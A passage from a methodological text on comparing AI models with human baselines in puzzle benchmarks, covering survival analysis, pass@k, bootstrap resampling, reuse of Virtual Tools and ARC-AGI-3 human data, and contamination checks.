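3. Multiply this by the share who had not solved the puzzle before. If S(k) is the share still unsuccessful after k attempts, then S(0) = 1 and S(k) = S(k − 1) × (1 − d_k/n_k).

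The cumulative solve curve is then 1 − S(k).

| Attempt | People who make it | People who solve on it | Estimated share of people still unsuccessful | Share of model runs still unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 30% | 40% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 15% | 40% |
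| 9 | 1 | 0 | 15% | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | – | – | 40% |

Four people make a sixth attempt. One succeeds and one quits, which leaves two for the seventh. An estimated 85% of people would solve the puzzle within nine attempts, slightly more than the 80% who did, because the person who quit after six might have succeeded later. The end of the curve is unreliable, since a single success among two people halves the estimated share who have not solved the puzzle.

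The same table gives the mean number of attempts up to a cap. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) recommends the same kind of average for clinical trials. A person or run that hasn't succeeded by the cap counts as having used every attempt. The model's mean is (4 + 4 + 40)/10 = 4.8, since four runs took one attempt, two took two and four took ten.

For people, the calculation uses the Kaplan-Meier column. Everyone makes a first attempt, 90% need a second, 70% need a third, and so on. Adding up the shares who need each of the ten attempts gives the mean:

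S(0) + S(1) + … + S(9) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 5.0

The cap affects the result. With a cap of five, the means are 2.8 for the model and 3.7 for people. With a cap of 20, the model's mean would be 8.8 if its four unsuccessful runs kept failing, and the people's mean could not exceed 7.1. Royston and Parmar therefore want researchers to state the cap. Publishing the whole curve is also useful, because the similar means of 4.8 and 5.0 hide the fact that the model succeeds quickly or never, while people usually succeed eventually.

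### Why quitting can break the method

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is valid only if those who leave would have done as well later as those who stay. Clark and colleagues describe patients who withdraw from a trial because they are getting worse, which makes the results from the remaining patients too optimistic. Someone who quits a puzzle may well have run out of ideas, in which case the 85% in the example is too high.

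How often people give up is unclear. *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering* found that people seldom gave up on reasoning tests, though its authors expected them to do so more often on harder tasks. In *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, most students kept trying even when a problem had no solution. People also leave because they are bored or have to return to work.

When nobody knows why people quit, a researcher can calculate the result under the two most extreme assumptions. If both quitters in the example would have succeeded on their next attempt, the mean number of attempts, counted up to the cap, is 4.8. If they would never have succeeded, it is 5.1. People and the model are about equal in both cases. LeGris and colleagues calculated similar extremes for ARC, where 242 of the 946 people working on the harder set did not finish. Counting all the missing puzzles as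 failures gave a success rate of 55.9%, and counting them as successes gave 68.9%. They considered both extremes unrealistic, but the 13-percentage-point range is larger than many of the differences reported between people and models.

Stopping a run at a cap the researcher chose in advance is harmless, because the cap doesn't depend on how the run is going. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used these methods on 84,540 runs in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. The model held out to the end in about 82% of runs, and the mean up to the cap was 16.47 steps. Censoring is usually of this kind in data from models, but often not in data from people. Wason's participants, for instance, had 45 minutes and could give up, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues' models had to play for 45 turns.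 Of Wason's 29 participants, 21 (72%) found the rule. This is almost exactly Gemini's rate, but the match means very little because the limits and the rules to discover were different.

### At least one correct answer in k samples

AI researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples from a model is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. The researcher draws n samples, with n at least as large as k, and counts how many are correct. The estimate is the probability that k of those n samples, picked at random, would include at least one correct sample.

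In the invented example, the model's first attempts are ten independent samples, of which four are correct. There are C(10, 2) = 45 ways to choose two samples from ten, and C(6, 2) = 15 ways to choose two from the six wrong ones. So 15 of the 45 pairs contain no correct answer, and pass@2 is 1 − 15/45 = 0.67. In general:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k wrong samples, every selection includes a correct one and pass@k is 1.

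The formula is right on average, whatever the model's true chance of success, p, because any k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, even if they are picked at random from a larger batch. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.64 here, produces an estimate that is too low on average. This calculation is equivalent to drawing samples with replacement, so it sometimes counts the same failure twice. If p were 0.4, the true chance of at least one success in two samples would be 0.64, but the estimate would average about 0.62 over many experiments with ten samples each.

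Researchers have to calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging. If a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, its average success rate is 50% however many samples it gets. Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to that average would predict 75% for two samples.

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which sample is correct. Codex-S, a programming model tested by Chen and colleagues, solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one sample and 77.5% with at least one of 100. It solved 44.5% when they submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. Software developers can often find a working program by running tests, but students can't hand in 100 different answers and get credit for the best one.

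### Why samples are not successive attempts

Chen and colleagues suggest that drawing many samples approximates how programmers try different approaches and fix bugs. The approximation is loose because independent samples, like the 20 runs on the sliding puzzle, use no information from earlier attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula is valid only for independent draws.

For successive attempts, the chance of success within k attempts is:

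1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

Here p₂ is the chance of succeeding on the second attempt after failing the first, and so on. When every p is the same, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k. In another invented case, a model without memory has a 30% chance each time, while a learner starts at 10% and gains ten percentage points with each failure:

| Solved within | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
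| Model, always 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Learner, from 10% to 50% | 10% | 28% | 50% | 70% | 85% |

A learner and a model can look equally good after five attempts at a puzzle, even though the learner's chance of success on each new attempt has risen to 50% and the model's is still 30%. The learner would then do much better on a similar puzzle the next day.

Learning is hard to see in group results because the strongest people succeed early and make no further attempts. Of the people in H-ARC who failed an ARC puzzle on the first attempt, about 24% solved it on the second, and of those who failed twice, about 10% solved it on the third. If everyone had kept the first-attempt success rate of 47.8% on every attempt, 86% would have succeeded within three, not 64.2%. The later attempts came mostly from people who were struggling with hard puzzles, so the falling rates don't mean that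 people get worse with practice. LeGris and colleagues stopped most participants from submitting the same wrong grid twice, after noticing that about 8% of wrong second and third submissions were repeats. Independent samples from a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

Memory of earlier attempts can also lower a model's success rate. In the first example, 40% of the model's first attempts succeed. If later attempts were fresh starts, only about 0.6% of runs would fail ten times, but 40% do. A plausible explanation for such a result is that failed attempts stay in the model's input and it keeps producing variations on them. The model's pass@10, calculated from the first attempts, is 100%, while its success rate within ten successive attempts is 60%. Only the second figure is comparable with the people's results.

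If people had three attempts with feedback, the model should get three attempts with the same feedback and a record of what it has tried. Pass@3 is closer to the chance that at least one of three beginners succeeds on a first attempt.

### Many runs and many people

Comparing ten samples from one model with ten people is still imperfect, because people have different educations, habits and blind spots, while the samples come from the same network and differ only because the software picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature, which has no equivalent for a group of people, controls the amount of randomness. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100 samples, since more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one.

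*CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on psychology experiments, reports that models' judgments were more confident and less spread out than people's. Using several models does not fully solve this problem, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to fail on the same experiments.

A thousand runs of one model measure that model's success rate precisely, but they don't show how models in general would do, whereas testing a thousand people shows how people in general would do. The percentages also mean different things. A model that solves a puzzle in 60% of runs succeeds six times in ten. If 80% of people solve it, that could mean that eight people in ten can always solve such a puzzle and two never can, or that everyone has an 80% chance. One result per person isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

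A success rate depends on which problems were chosen as well as which people tried them, and an error range should normally reflect both. Suppose that 100 people each try four problems, and that 95%, 90%, 40% and 15% of them succeed, for an average of 60%. Another 100 people would probably average within a few points of that on the same problems. But the standard error from using only four problems is nearly 20 points, so another four of the same kind could easily average 40% or 80%.

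One way to include both sources of uncertainty is the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new group at random from the people in the study, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original.
2. Draw a new set of problems in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the people's average and the model's on those problems, redrawing the model's runs too.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

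Each round of resampling should use the same problems for people and the model, because a hard set lowers both scores. Resampling only the people is appropriate if the conclusion is limited to those particular problems, but a benchmark is usually meant to represent a wider ability. For most of their model scores, Kelly and colleagues resampled whole groups of related questions, because treating similar questions as independent would make the range too narrow.

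### The average person, the best person and any of ten people

On the harder ARC set, the average success rate within three attempts was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. About ten people tried each puzzle, and different people solved different ones, so 98.8% is the score of a team of ten with three attempts each and somebody to pick out the right answer, not the score of any individual. Such a score can be high even when individuals do badly. If everyone had a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of ten would solve it 97% of the time.

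The figure is good evidence that almost all the puzzles are solvable, which matters when judging a model's failures. But a model that scores 90% has done much better than the average participant, so it has not fallen short of "human performance" in any ordinary sense.

The best person's success rate is a different baseline, and the H-ARC data can't identify that person. Each participant saw only a handful of puzzles, and a third of them solved every puzzle they tried on the harder set. Choosing the top scorer from a large group also favors people who got lucky, so a researcher who wants an expert baseline should choose the expert before testing or retest the top scorers on new problems.

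### Being right once and being right every time

A single-try success rate can hide unreliability. In the earlier example, where four of ten samples were correct, the chance that two randomly chosen samples are both correct is C(4, 2)/C(10, 2) = 6/45, or 13%. Kelly and colleagues write this measure as pass^k, with k = 2 here. The same model therefore scores 13% if it has to be right on both of two tries, 40% if it gets one try, and 67% if it has to be right at least once in two tries.

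Humanity's First Exam tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time, including questions that involve counting objects in a picture. Each of its 136 families contains a question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each version and estimated the chance that four answers to each of the four versions, 16 in total, would all be correct. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on the 16-answer measure. Small differences between models also grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

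Scores inevitably drop somewhat when one mistake in 16 counts as failure. A model with a 97% success rate and independent errors would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

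People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the top five models beat the average person on a single try. The human figure is probably somewhat inflated because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved. If every question had a true success rate of 80%, that rule alone would raise the observed rate to 87.5%.

Whether people are more consistent than models is unknown, because each person answered a question once and nobody saw the variants. If people's mistakes were independent, an average person would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time. If the same people always failed on the same families, the figure would be about 91%. Giving people all four variants would help, but asking them the identical question four times wouldn't settle it, because they would remember their answers.

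## Reusing published human data on physical puzzles

Physical puzzles are a useful case for studying how researchers reuse human data, because Allen and colleagues, whose cumulative solve curves were discussed in the previous section, released the moves people made in their game. They collected the data to study how people think, not to test AI models.

### The game and its players

The game, Virtual Tools, takes place in a flat scene with a red object, usually a ball, and a green goal area. The player chooses one of three unfamiliar shapes to use as a tool and places it in the scene, and gravity then switches on. In a level with a catapult, for example, a tool that lands on one end may throw the ball towards the goal. If the red object misses the goal, the player resets the scene and tries again. Each attempt allows only one placement, so an attempt and an action are the same thing here.

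Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The experiment had 20 levels, including six pairs whose two versions differed slightly in the objects or the goal. Each person played 14 levels: the eight unpaired ones and one randomly chosen version from each pair. An unpaired level could therefore have 94 players, but each version in a pair only about 47, which makes success rates for the paired levels less precise.

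On average, 81% of players solved a level, with a range from 31% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. Players made an average of 4.5 attempts per level, ranging from 1.5 to 9.4 across levels. Because the levels vary this much, the human baseline for a model tested on only five of them could change greatly depending on which five were chosen.

People could move on once they had solved a level or once two minutes had passed, but they could also keep trying an unsolved level after two minutes. Anyone who left a level unsolved had therefore chosen to give up, which is the troublesome kind of censoring.

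### A program that plays like people

Allen and colleagues also wrote a program called SSUP, short for "Sample, Simulate, Update", as a theory of how people solve these puzzles. It is not a language model. It works in three steps:

1. It picks a movable object and considers placing one of the tools above or below it.
2. It simulates that placement four times with random errors in the collisions, and scores it by how much closer the red object gets to the goal than it would have without a tool. If the score is high enough, the program makes the placement in the real game. If it has considered several candidates without finding a good one, it settles for the best so far.
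3. It uses the results of its simulations and its real attempts to concentrate on more promising placements.

SSUP needed 4.24 attempts on average, against 4.48 for people. The averages could be close even if the program needed far fewer attempts than people on some levels and far more on others, so the researchers also compared results level by level. The correlation was 0.71 for the number of attempts and 0.86 for the success rate, where 1 would mean the program's results rose and fell exactly in line with people's. They also drew a cumulative solve curve for each level, and the program's curve was often similar to the human one.

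There were exceptions, such as a level where the easiest way to get the ball out of a container is to put a tool underneath and tip the container over. SSUP found this solution quickly, while many people tried to knock the container over from above and took much longer. The overall averages of 4.24 and 4.48 do not show this difference.

The program had adjustable settings, such as the number of simulations, so some of its agreement with people might have come from choosing those settings well. To test this, Allen and colleagues designed ten more levels, recruited 50 new people and kept the settings the same. The program's correlations with the human data were 0.85 for attempts and 0.95 for success rates, which is better evidence than the original result. But removing the third step, in which the program learns from its results, no longer made a statistically reliable difference. The new results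 therefore give stronger support to the idea that people imagine the outcome before they act than to SSUP's account of how people learn from failure.

SSUP's results are also weak evidence of how good AI is at physics. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* that SSUP runs its simulations on the game's own physics engine, with some noise added, and is meant to model human behaviour. A more conventional AI program, trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels, solved the test levels at a rate barely above chance.

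### Testing a new model against old records

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a current language model with the 94 players. A sensible procedure would be:

1. Get the trial-level records, ideally with one row per placement that gives the person, the level, the tool, its position, the time and the outcome.
2. Recalculate the published figures. If the average number of attempts comes out as 5.2 instead of 4.5, the researcher has misunderstood something, such as whether the average includes people who never solved the level.
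3. Find out whom the original researchers excluded and why. If they dropped people whose browser crashed, it is fair to drop model runs in which the connection failed. If they kept people who placed tools at random, the researcher should keep model runs that do the same.
4. Rebuild the interface, so that the model gets the same information and can make the same moves.
5. Replace the time limit with a limit on attempts.
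6. Recut the human records to that limit.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) applies a stricter version of the second step to an *ARC-AGI-3* game for which both human and model plays are public. The researchers fed the recorded actions back into the game's own code and compared the resulting boards with the recorded ones. The boards matched in full for all four model plays and for five of the seven human recordings. The researchers used only human recordings from the current version of the game, which was sensible because a small change to a level can make old results incomparable.

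Replaying the records also showed a difference between people and the model that no published average would have contained. In the third level, the player has to change the colour of a key before taking it to the goal. All four model plays included a correct mention of the colour-changing tile, but in three of them the model first walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player went to the colour tile before the tile that turns the key.

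Rebuilding the interface is hard because people watched the objects move. A still image of the final scene would show that the ball had missed the goal but not that it had bounced off a ledge on the way. The researcher could send the model a series of frames or a list of positions over time, though the list would be more precise than anything people saw. The scene also contains regions where the player may not put a tool. If the human interface rejected such placements without counting them as attempts, a model's illegal placements shouldn't count either.

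Two minutes can't be converted exactly into a number of attempts, because some players think for a minute before their first placement and others make five placements in that time. The records can show how many attempts people had made when they became free to leave, so the researcher could choose a limit that most of them reached. A high limit would mostly measure the persistence of the few people who stayed, while a low one would exclude many late successes, especially on the level where people averaged 9.4 attempts.

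If the limit is ten attempts, for example, a person who succeeded on the twelfth counts as unsuccessful, even though the original study recorded a success. Someone who left after six failures is censored and does not count as having failed ten times. Botos and colleagues reanalyzed records of video-game play in a similar way.

### When only averages are available

Most of this procedure is impossible if the original study published only averages. For example, everyone in two groups of ten might solve a puzzle, with both groups averaging 4.5 attempts. In one group, five people succeed on the fourth attempt and five on the fifth. In the other, seven succeed on the first, one on the twelfth and two on the thirteenth. If the model gets three attempts, the human success rate to compare it with is 0% for the first group and 70% for the second, and you can't tell from the average which rate applies.

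With only averages, a researcher also can't correct for people who quit, apply different exclusions or resample the participants to calculate a margin of error. Individual records make all of this possible, even years later. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) compares models with people using human data that Li and colleagues released in 2023. Reanalysing that data participant by participant provided a confidence interval for the human effect being compared.

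If the original researchers no longer have the records, the best remaining option is to copy their protocol exactly, including its limits, and compare only the published figures. That may be difficult for Virtual Tools, because participants were free to leave after two minutes and a language model has no natural equivalent of that option.

### A comparison with a limit of ten attempts

Melnik and colleagues reported at the end of 2023 that nobody had proposed a machine-learning solution to Virtual Tools. *Causal-PIK* (Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning program of the same name on the original 20 levels and compared it with Allen and colleagues' players. The program predicts which placements will have similar effects, so it can use one failure to judge similar placements it hasn't tried. The researchers ran it 100 times per level with a limit of ten attempts.

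They used a score called AUCCESS, which rewards early solutions. If s_k is the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts and K is the limit, then

AUCCESS = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K), where w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k)

For a single puzzle solved on attempt j, s_k is 0 before that attempt and 100 from then on. Most of the logarithms cancel, which leaves a simpler formula:

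100 × (1 − log(j) / log(K + 1))

| Solved on attempt | Score with a limit of 10 | Score with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 | 85 |
| 5 | 33 | 65 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

On Virtual Tools, Causal-PIK scored 65, SSUP 58, people 53 and random placements 16. Someone who solved every level on the third attempt would score close to 53, although people solved some levels right away and never solved others.

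The program did better than people on this measure, but three differences in the conditions could have helped it. First, it simulated nine placements before its first attempt on a level, which the researchers did not count as attempts, and its five best candidates before each real placement. Parés-Morlans and colleagues reasonably compare this to people imagining what will happen, but people do this without a physics engine. Second, the program's prediction component had trained on ten variations of each test level, while people had no such practice. Third, the program could always make up to ten attempts, while people could leave earlier, which lowers their score unless the analysis corrects for it.

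The same study shows why people and models need the same attempt limit. The researchers also tested Causal-PIK on PHYRE, a similar game in which the player places a ball so that two objects touch for at least three seconds. The 50 people they recruited had ten attempts per puzzle and scored 36.6. Causal-PIK scored 41.6 with a limit of 100 attempts but only 24.8 with a limit of ten. Only the ten-attempt scores are comparable, and the paper treats them as an exception to its claim that the program scores higher than people. As the table shows, a solution on the tenth attempt is worth 4 points under a limit of ten and 50 under a limit of 100.

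Causal-PIK scored higher than SSUP on Virtual Tools but resembled people less closely. Its scores on individual levels had a correlation of 0.63 with people's scores, compared with 0.71 for SSUP, partly because Causal-PIK solved several levels that people found very difficult.

### Language models on similar puzzles

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on Virtual Tools. The closest results come from PHYRE. In *DeepPHY* (2025), models chose a cell in a grid and a size for the ball. After each failure, they received a summary of their earlier attempts and an instruction not to repeat them. Most models solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles on the first attempt, and the best, OpenAI's o3, had solved 23.1% after ten attempts. The setup resembles the human one because the model is told when it fails and can respond, but o3 is now several generations old.

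*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of tools matters. The researchers built hard puzzles on top of PHYRE and gave models software to inspect the scene, change it and simulate what would happen. On the two hardest levels, models almost never succeeded without further help. The researchers then let the models practise on other versions of each level and had a second model turn the results into written advice. With that advice, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of new versions of one level and 76% of the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% and 96%.

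These percentages have no obvious counterpart in the Virtual Tools data. A run in Chandra and colleagues' study can contain many simulations, and it ends in success as soon as one solves the puzzle. A person playing Virtual Tools can test a placement only by making it, which uses up an attempt. To compare the two, a researcher would have to count each simulation of a complete placement as an attempt, or give people the same simulator. The written advice is another difference, since it resembles coaching from someone who has studied other versions of the same level.

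### Children in a virtual arena

Researchers have also compared language models with published human data in Animal-AI, a more lifelike, three-dimensional virtual arena where the player moves around, avoids hazards and collects coloured balls. Its tasks imitate experiments on animals, such as finding food that has gone out of sight. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues published data from 59 children aged six to ten who played 40 of these tasks, four from each of ten levels. In 2024, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*).

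Each model tried every task three times, for 12 trials per level. The models completed some tasks on the two easiest levels but few on the harder ones, and the children did better on every level. With only 12 trials, even a model that fails every time could have a true success rate of up to 24%, according to the Wilson interval, and three tries at one task provide less information than one try at each of three tasks. The overall result holds despite this uncertainty, but small differences between the models are meaningless.

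The protocols differed in several ways, most of them to the models' disadvantage:

| | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A two-minute video | Written instructions, and in a second experiment a worked example with images |
| Control | A new action at every moment | Short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees, go forward 10" |
| Sight | Continuous | One image after each script |
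| Limit | The arena's time limit | The time limit and at most 30 scripts |
| Experience | Could learn over the 40 tasks | Started each task afresh |

A model that turned 180 degrees, for instance, got an image only at the end of the turn, so it could miss a ball to its side that a child would have seen in passing. Models also often walked slightly past a ball and needed extra scripts to get back to it. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the reasoning the tasks were meant to test. They imposed the limit of 30 scripts and wiped the models' memory between tasks to save money.

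In the second experiment, which covered only the three easiest levels, the researchers tried to correct one mismatch by giving the models a worked example in place of the children's introductory video. This made no notable difference overall, although GPT-4o improved on two of the levels. The missing introduction therefore probably wasn't the main reason for the gap. The researchers did not test the effect of the controls or the single images, so the study doesn't establish that the models lacked the children's common sense about objects. It also tested only 2024 models, and its results don't show how current ones would do.

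### Rodents and reconstructed baselines

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) used animal results that were even further from the model's task. It turned nine classic rat and mouse experiments, including mazes and a box with levers, into small maps made of text characters. The models were not told the goal and had to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, the best open-weight model in 68.0%, and random moves in 38.0%. The figure for rodents was 78.9%.

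The rodent score of 78.9% is the average of nine estimates, all round numbers between 70% and 90%. The original experiments mostly measured other things, such as the length of a mouse's path to a platform, so Bugaud used published learning curves to estimate how often a trained animal would have met a yes-or-no standard of success. He describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points and warns against treating them as precise.

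The estimate for a task in which rats learn to avoid a shock shows how much the estimates depended on judgment. Bugaud used 70%, the result for rats that had exercised on a treadmill. Rats that had not exercised reached about 53%. Using 53% would lower the nine-task average only to 77%, but it would change the comparison on this task considerably, since most of the leading models scored between 10% and 40%.

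The conditions differed too. The rodent figures are for animals that had completed four to thirty training sessions, while the models had a single run. On the other hand, the platform in one maze was supposed to be hidden, but the map showed its symbol, and a simple search program found it every time.

The scoring also favoured the models. Bugaud showed each task in three text formats and counted each model's best result, so a model could score higher through luck as well as through a suitable format. He reports that using only the standard format lowers a model's score by about 5 to 15 percentage points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between roughly 72% and 82%, so it might fall below the rodent figure. The study supports the claim that leading models can now learn simple tasks from rewards alone, but it doesn't support ranking models against mice.

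### What released trials show about giving up

People in archived studies could usually stop trying, an option models usually lacked. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) used released data to study how long people and models keep working on a problem. The main source was H-ARC, the study of coloured-grid puzzles from the previous section, with 4,091 human trials on 400 puzzles. Wang measured the length of the reasoning text that models generated before answering. Since a second of human time has no fixed equivalent in text, Wang compared only relative differences within each group.

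Models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

The records of what people did on the grid only partly support the obvious explanation, which is that some people give up early while models keep generating text even when they are getting nowhere. People made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts but 79 in the slowest quarter, so many people who failed had worked hard. A quick failure is also ambiguous, because someone who confidently submits a wrong answer looks the same in the data as someone who has lost interest.

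The result was less clear on other tasks. On questions about everyday physical and social situations, the differences were in the same directions, but the difference for people was not statistically significant. On a test of logical relations, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, and each model made only five to eight errors.

The released files don't identify the participants, so nobody can tell whether the same people gave up repeatedly or everyone did so occasionally. They contain only one result per model on each puzzle, so comparing successes with failures mostly means comparing different models. The six reasoning models all have open weights, and leading closed models may behave differently.

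The study gives reason to doubt the standard correction for censoring's assumption that people who stop early are just like those who continue. Future studies could settle much of this by asking people why they stopped and by keeping an anonymous identifier for each participant.

### Puzzles that models may have seen

Contamination is a particular risk with published tasks, because tasks released for reuse are also available for training. The Virtual Tools levels have been online for years, together with about a thousand successful human placements. A model that had learned some of these placements could solve a level on the first attempt without predicting how anything would fall, whereas people in the original study were seeing the levels for the first time.

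The clearest evidence of exposure to a published benchmark comes from ARC. Language models receive its coloured grids as digits, each standing for a colour. During a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the ARC Prize Foundation found "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in the model's reasoning. Both match ARC's colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training.

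That conclusion is hard to dispute, since a model could hardly guess the code from bare digits. But knowing the code doesn't give a model the answers, and the foundation keeps its official test puzzles private. The foundation is concerned instead that a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, the model will have practised on something very like the test. The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC, whether or not anyone intended it, but the colour code alone doesn't show how much this practice raised the scores.

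A simple way to test whether a model has memorised solutions is to change a puzzle's appearance without changing its difficulty. In Virtual Tools, a researcher could give the objects new colours and names, or mirror the scene so that the correct placement moves from left to right. The physics stays the same, so the old human data should still be roughly valid. If the model's success rate falls sharply, or if it puts the tool where the original solution was, it was probably relying on memory. A small group of people should also try the altered version, in case the new names confuse people too.

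The six pairs of levels provide another test, because the two versions in each pair look similar but call for different play. People needed a different number of attempts for the two versions in every pair, and in four pairs even their first placements were distinguishable. A model that makes the same first placement in both versions may be recalling one of them, or may have overlooked the difference.

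Changing a puzzle's appearance doesn't help detect the broader kind of practice that worries the ARC Prize Foundation. Results on PHYRE suggest how large an advantage such practice can be. PHYRE has 25 types of puzzle with 100 variations each, and researchers can test a program either on new variations of familiar types or on unfamiliar types. Melnik and colleagues report that the best AUCCESS score was 86 on familiar types and 56 on unfamiliar ones, so moving a few objects is not enough to make a puzzle new. Familiarity helped Causal-PIK less. Its score rose only from 41.6 to 45 when Parés-Morlans and colleagues let its prediction component train on the types of puzzle in the test.

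Researchers can also look for contamination by testing how web search changes a model's scores. *BeyondBench* (2025) compares this effect for GPT-5 on fixed benchmarks and on benchmarks whose problems change. If search helps much more with the fixed problems, their answers are probably online and may also have been in the model's training data.

The most convincing test uses new types of level that nobody has published. It also needs new human data, because a model's score might fall just because the new levels are harder. Allen and colleagues' second experiment, in which 50 people played all ten new levels, is a good template. Those levels are now public, so a researcher would have to design others and keep them private until the models had finished. If the model matched people on the old levels but fell well behind them on the new ones, contamination would be a likely explanation. If it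 matched them on both, the old human data would be much safer to use.

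## The ARC-AGI-3 human study and its action counts

The ARC Prize Foundation designed a human study for *ARC-AGI-3*, whereas researchers who reuse archived data have to fit their model test to a study designed for another purpose. The foundation used its study to choose the benchmark's games and set the scale for scoring models, and it later released the recordings for the public games. It believes this is the largest human study for any AI benchmark. The study's headline figure, that humans can solve 100% of the games, is easy to misread.

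### The games and the players

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each with several levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits for each action. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players get no rules and no stated goal, so they must work out both by trying things. Each game's first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

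Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and describes them as significantly harder for both people and AI. It uses 55 of these, the "semi-private" set, for official tests of commercial models, and the other 55 for a competition.

For the human study, members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for each game they completed. Each person saw each game only once. People could restart the level they were on but couldn't return to a completed one. They saw a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and play ended after 30.

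The foundation has published three different participant counts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the post that released the recordings, gives 458. The technical report of April 2026 gives 486. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives "approximately 500", which is probably 486 rounded up. The foundation doesn't explain why the first two counts differ by 28. The extra 28 people may have attended later sessions, since testing ran several times a week, or the post may exclude people whose results the foundation discarded. The difference hardly matters, because each game's baseline depends on the ten or so people who played it.

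The rules for counting attempts matter more, because they raise the completion rate. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but a play counted as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes, so someone who gave up after a few key presses does not count as a failure. The foundation also excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

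The pay probably lowered the success rate. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per completed game, so they had a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1, so most people who failed had stopped long before the time limit. Nobody knows how many of them would have finished with more patience or a bigger bonus.

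### Solvable by someone, solved by most

"100% solvable by humans" means that at least two people completed each game in the benchmark. The figure results from the selection rule, because the foundation dropped or revised any game that fewer than two people completed. It is not any one person's score, since people got through about nine games per session and nobody played all 135.

Ordinary players completed every level in 145 of the 342 recorded plays (42%) of the 25 public games. All ten players completed the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35 and 2 of 12 completed sp80. Only six of the 25 games had a completion rate above 50%. One game has 54 plays, far more than the others, but giving each game equal weight raises the average completion rate only to 45%.

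People who didn't finish a game often completed many of its levels. On bp35, four of the 12 who failed had completed eight of the nine levels. Across all the public games, people completed about 63% of the levels they could have completed. The rates are probably lower on the private games, since those games are harder.

The two-person rule inevitably admits some games that most people can't complete. If a share p of the public can complete a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers do is:

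1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

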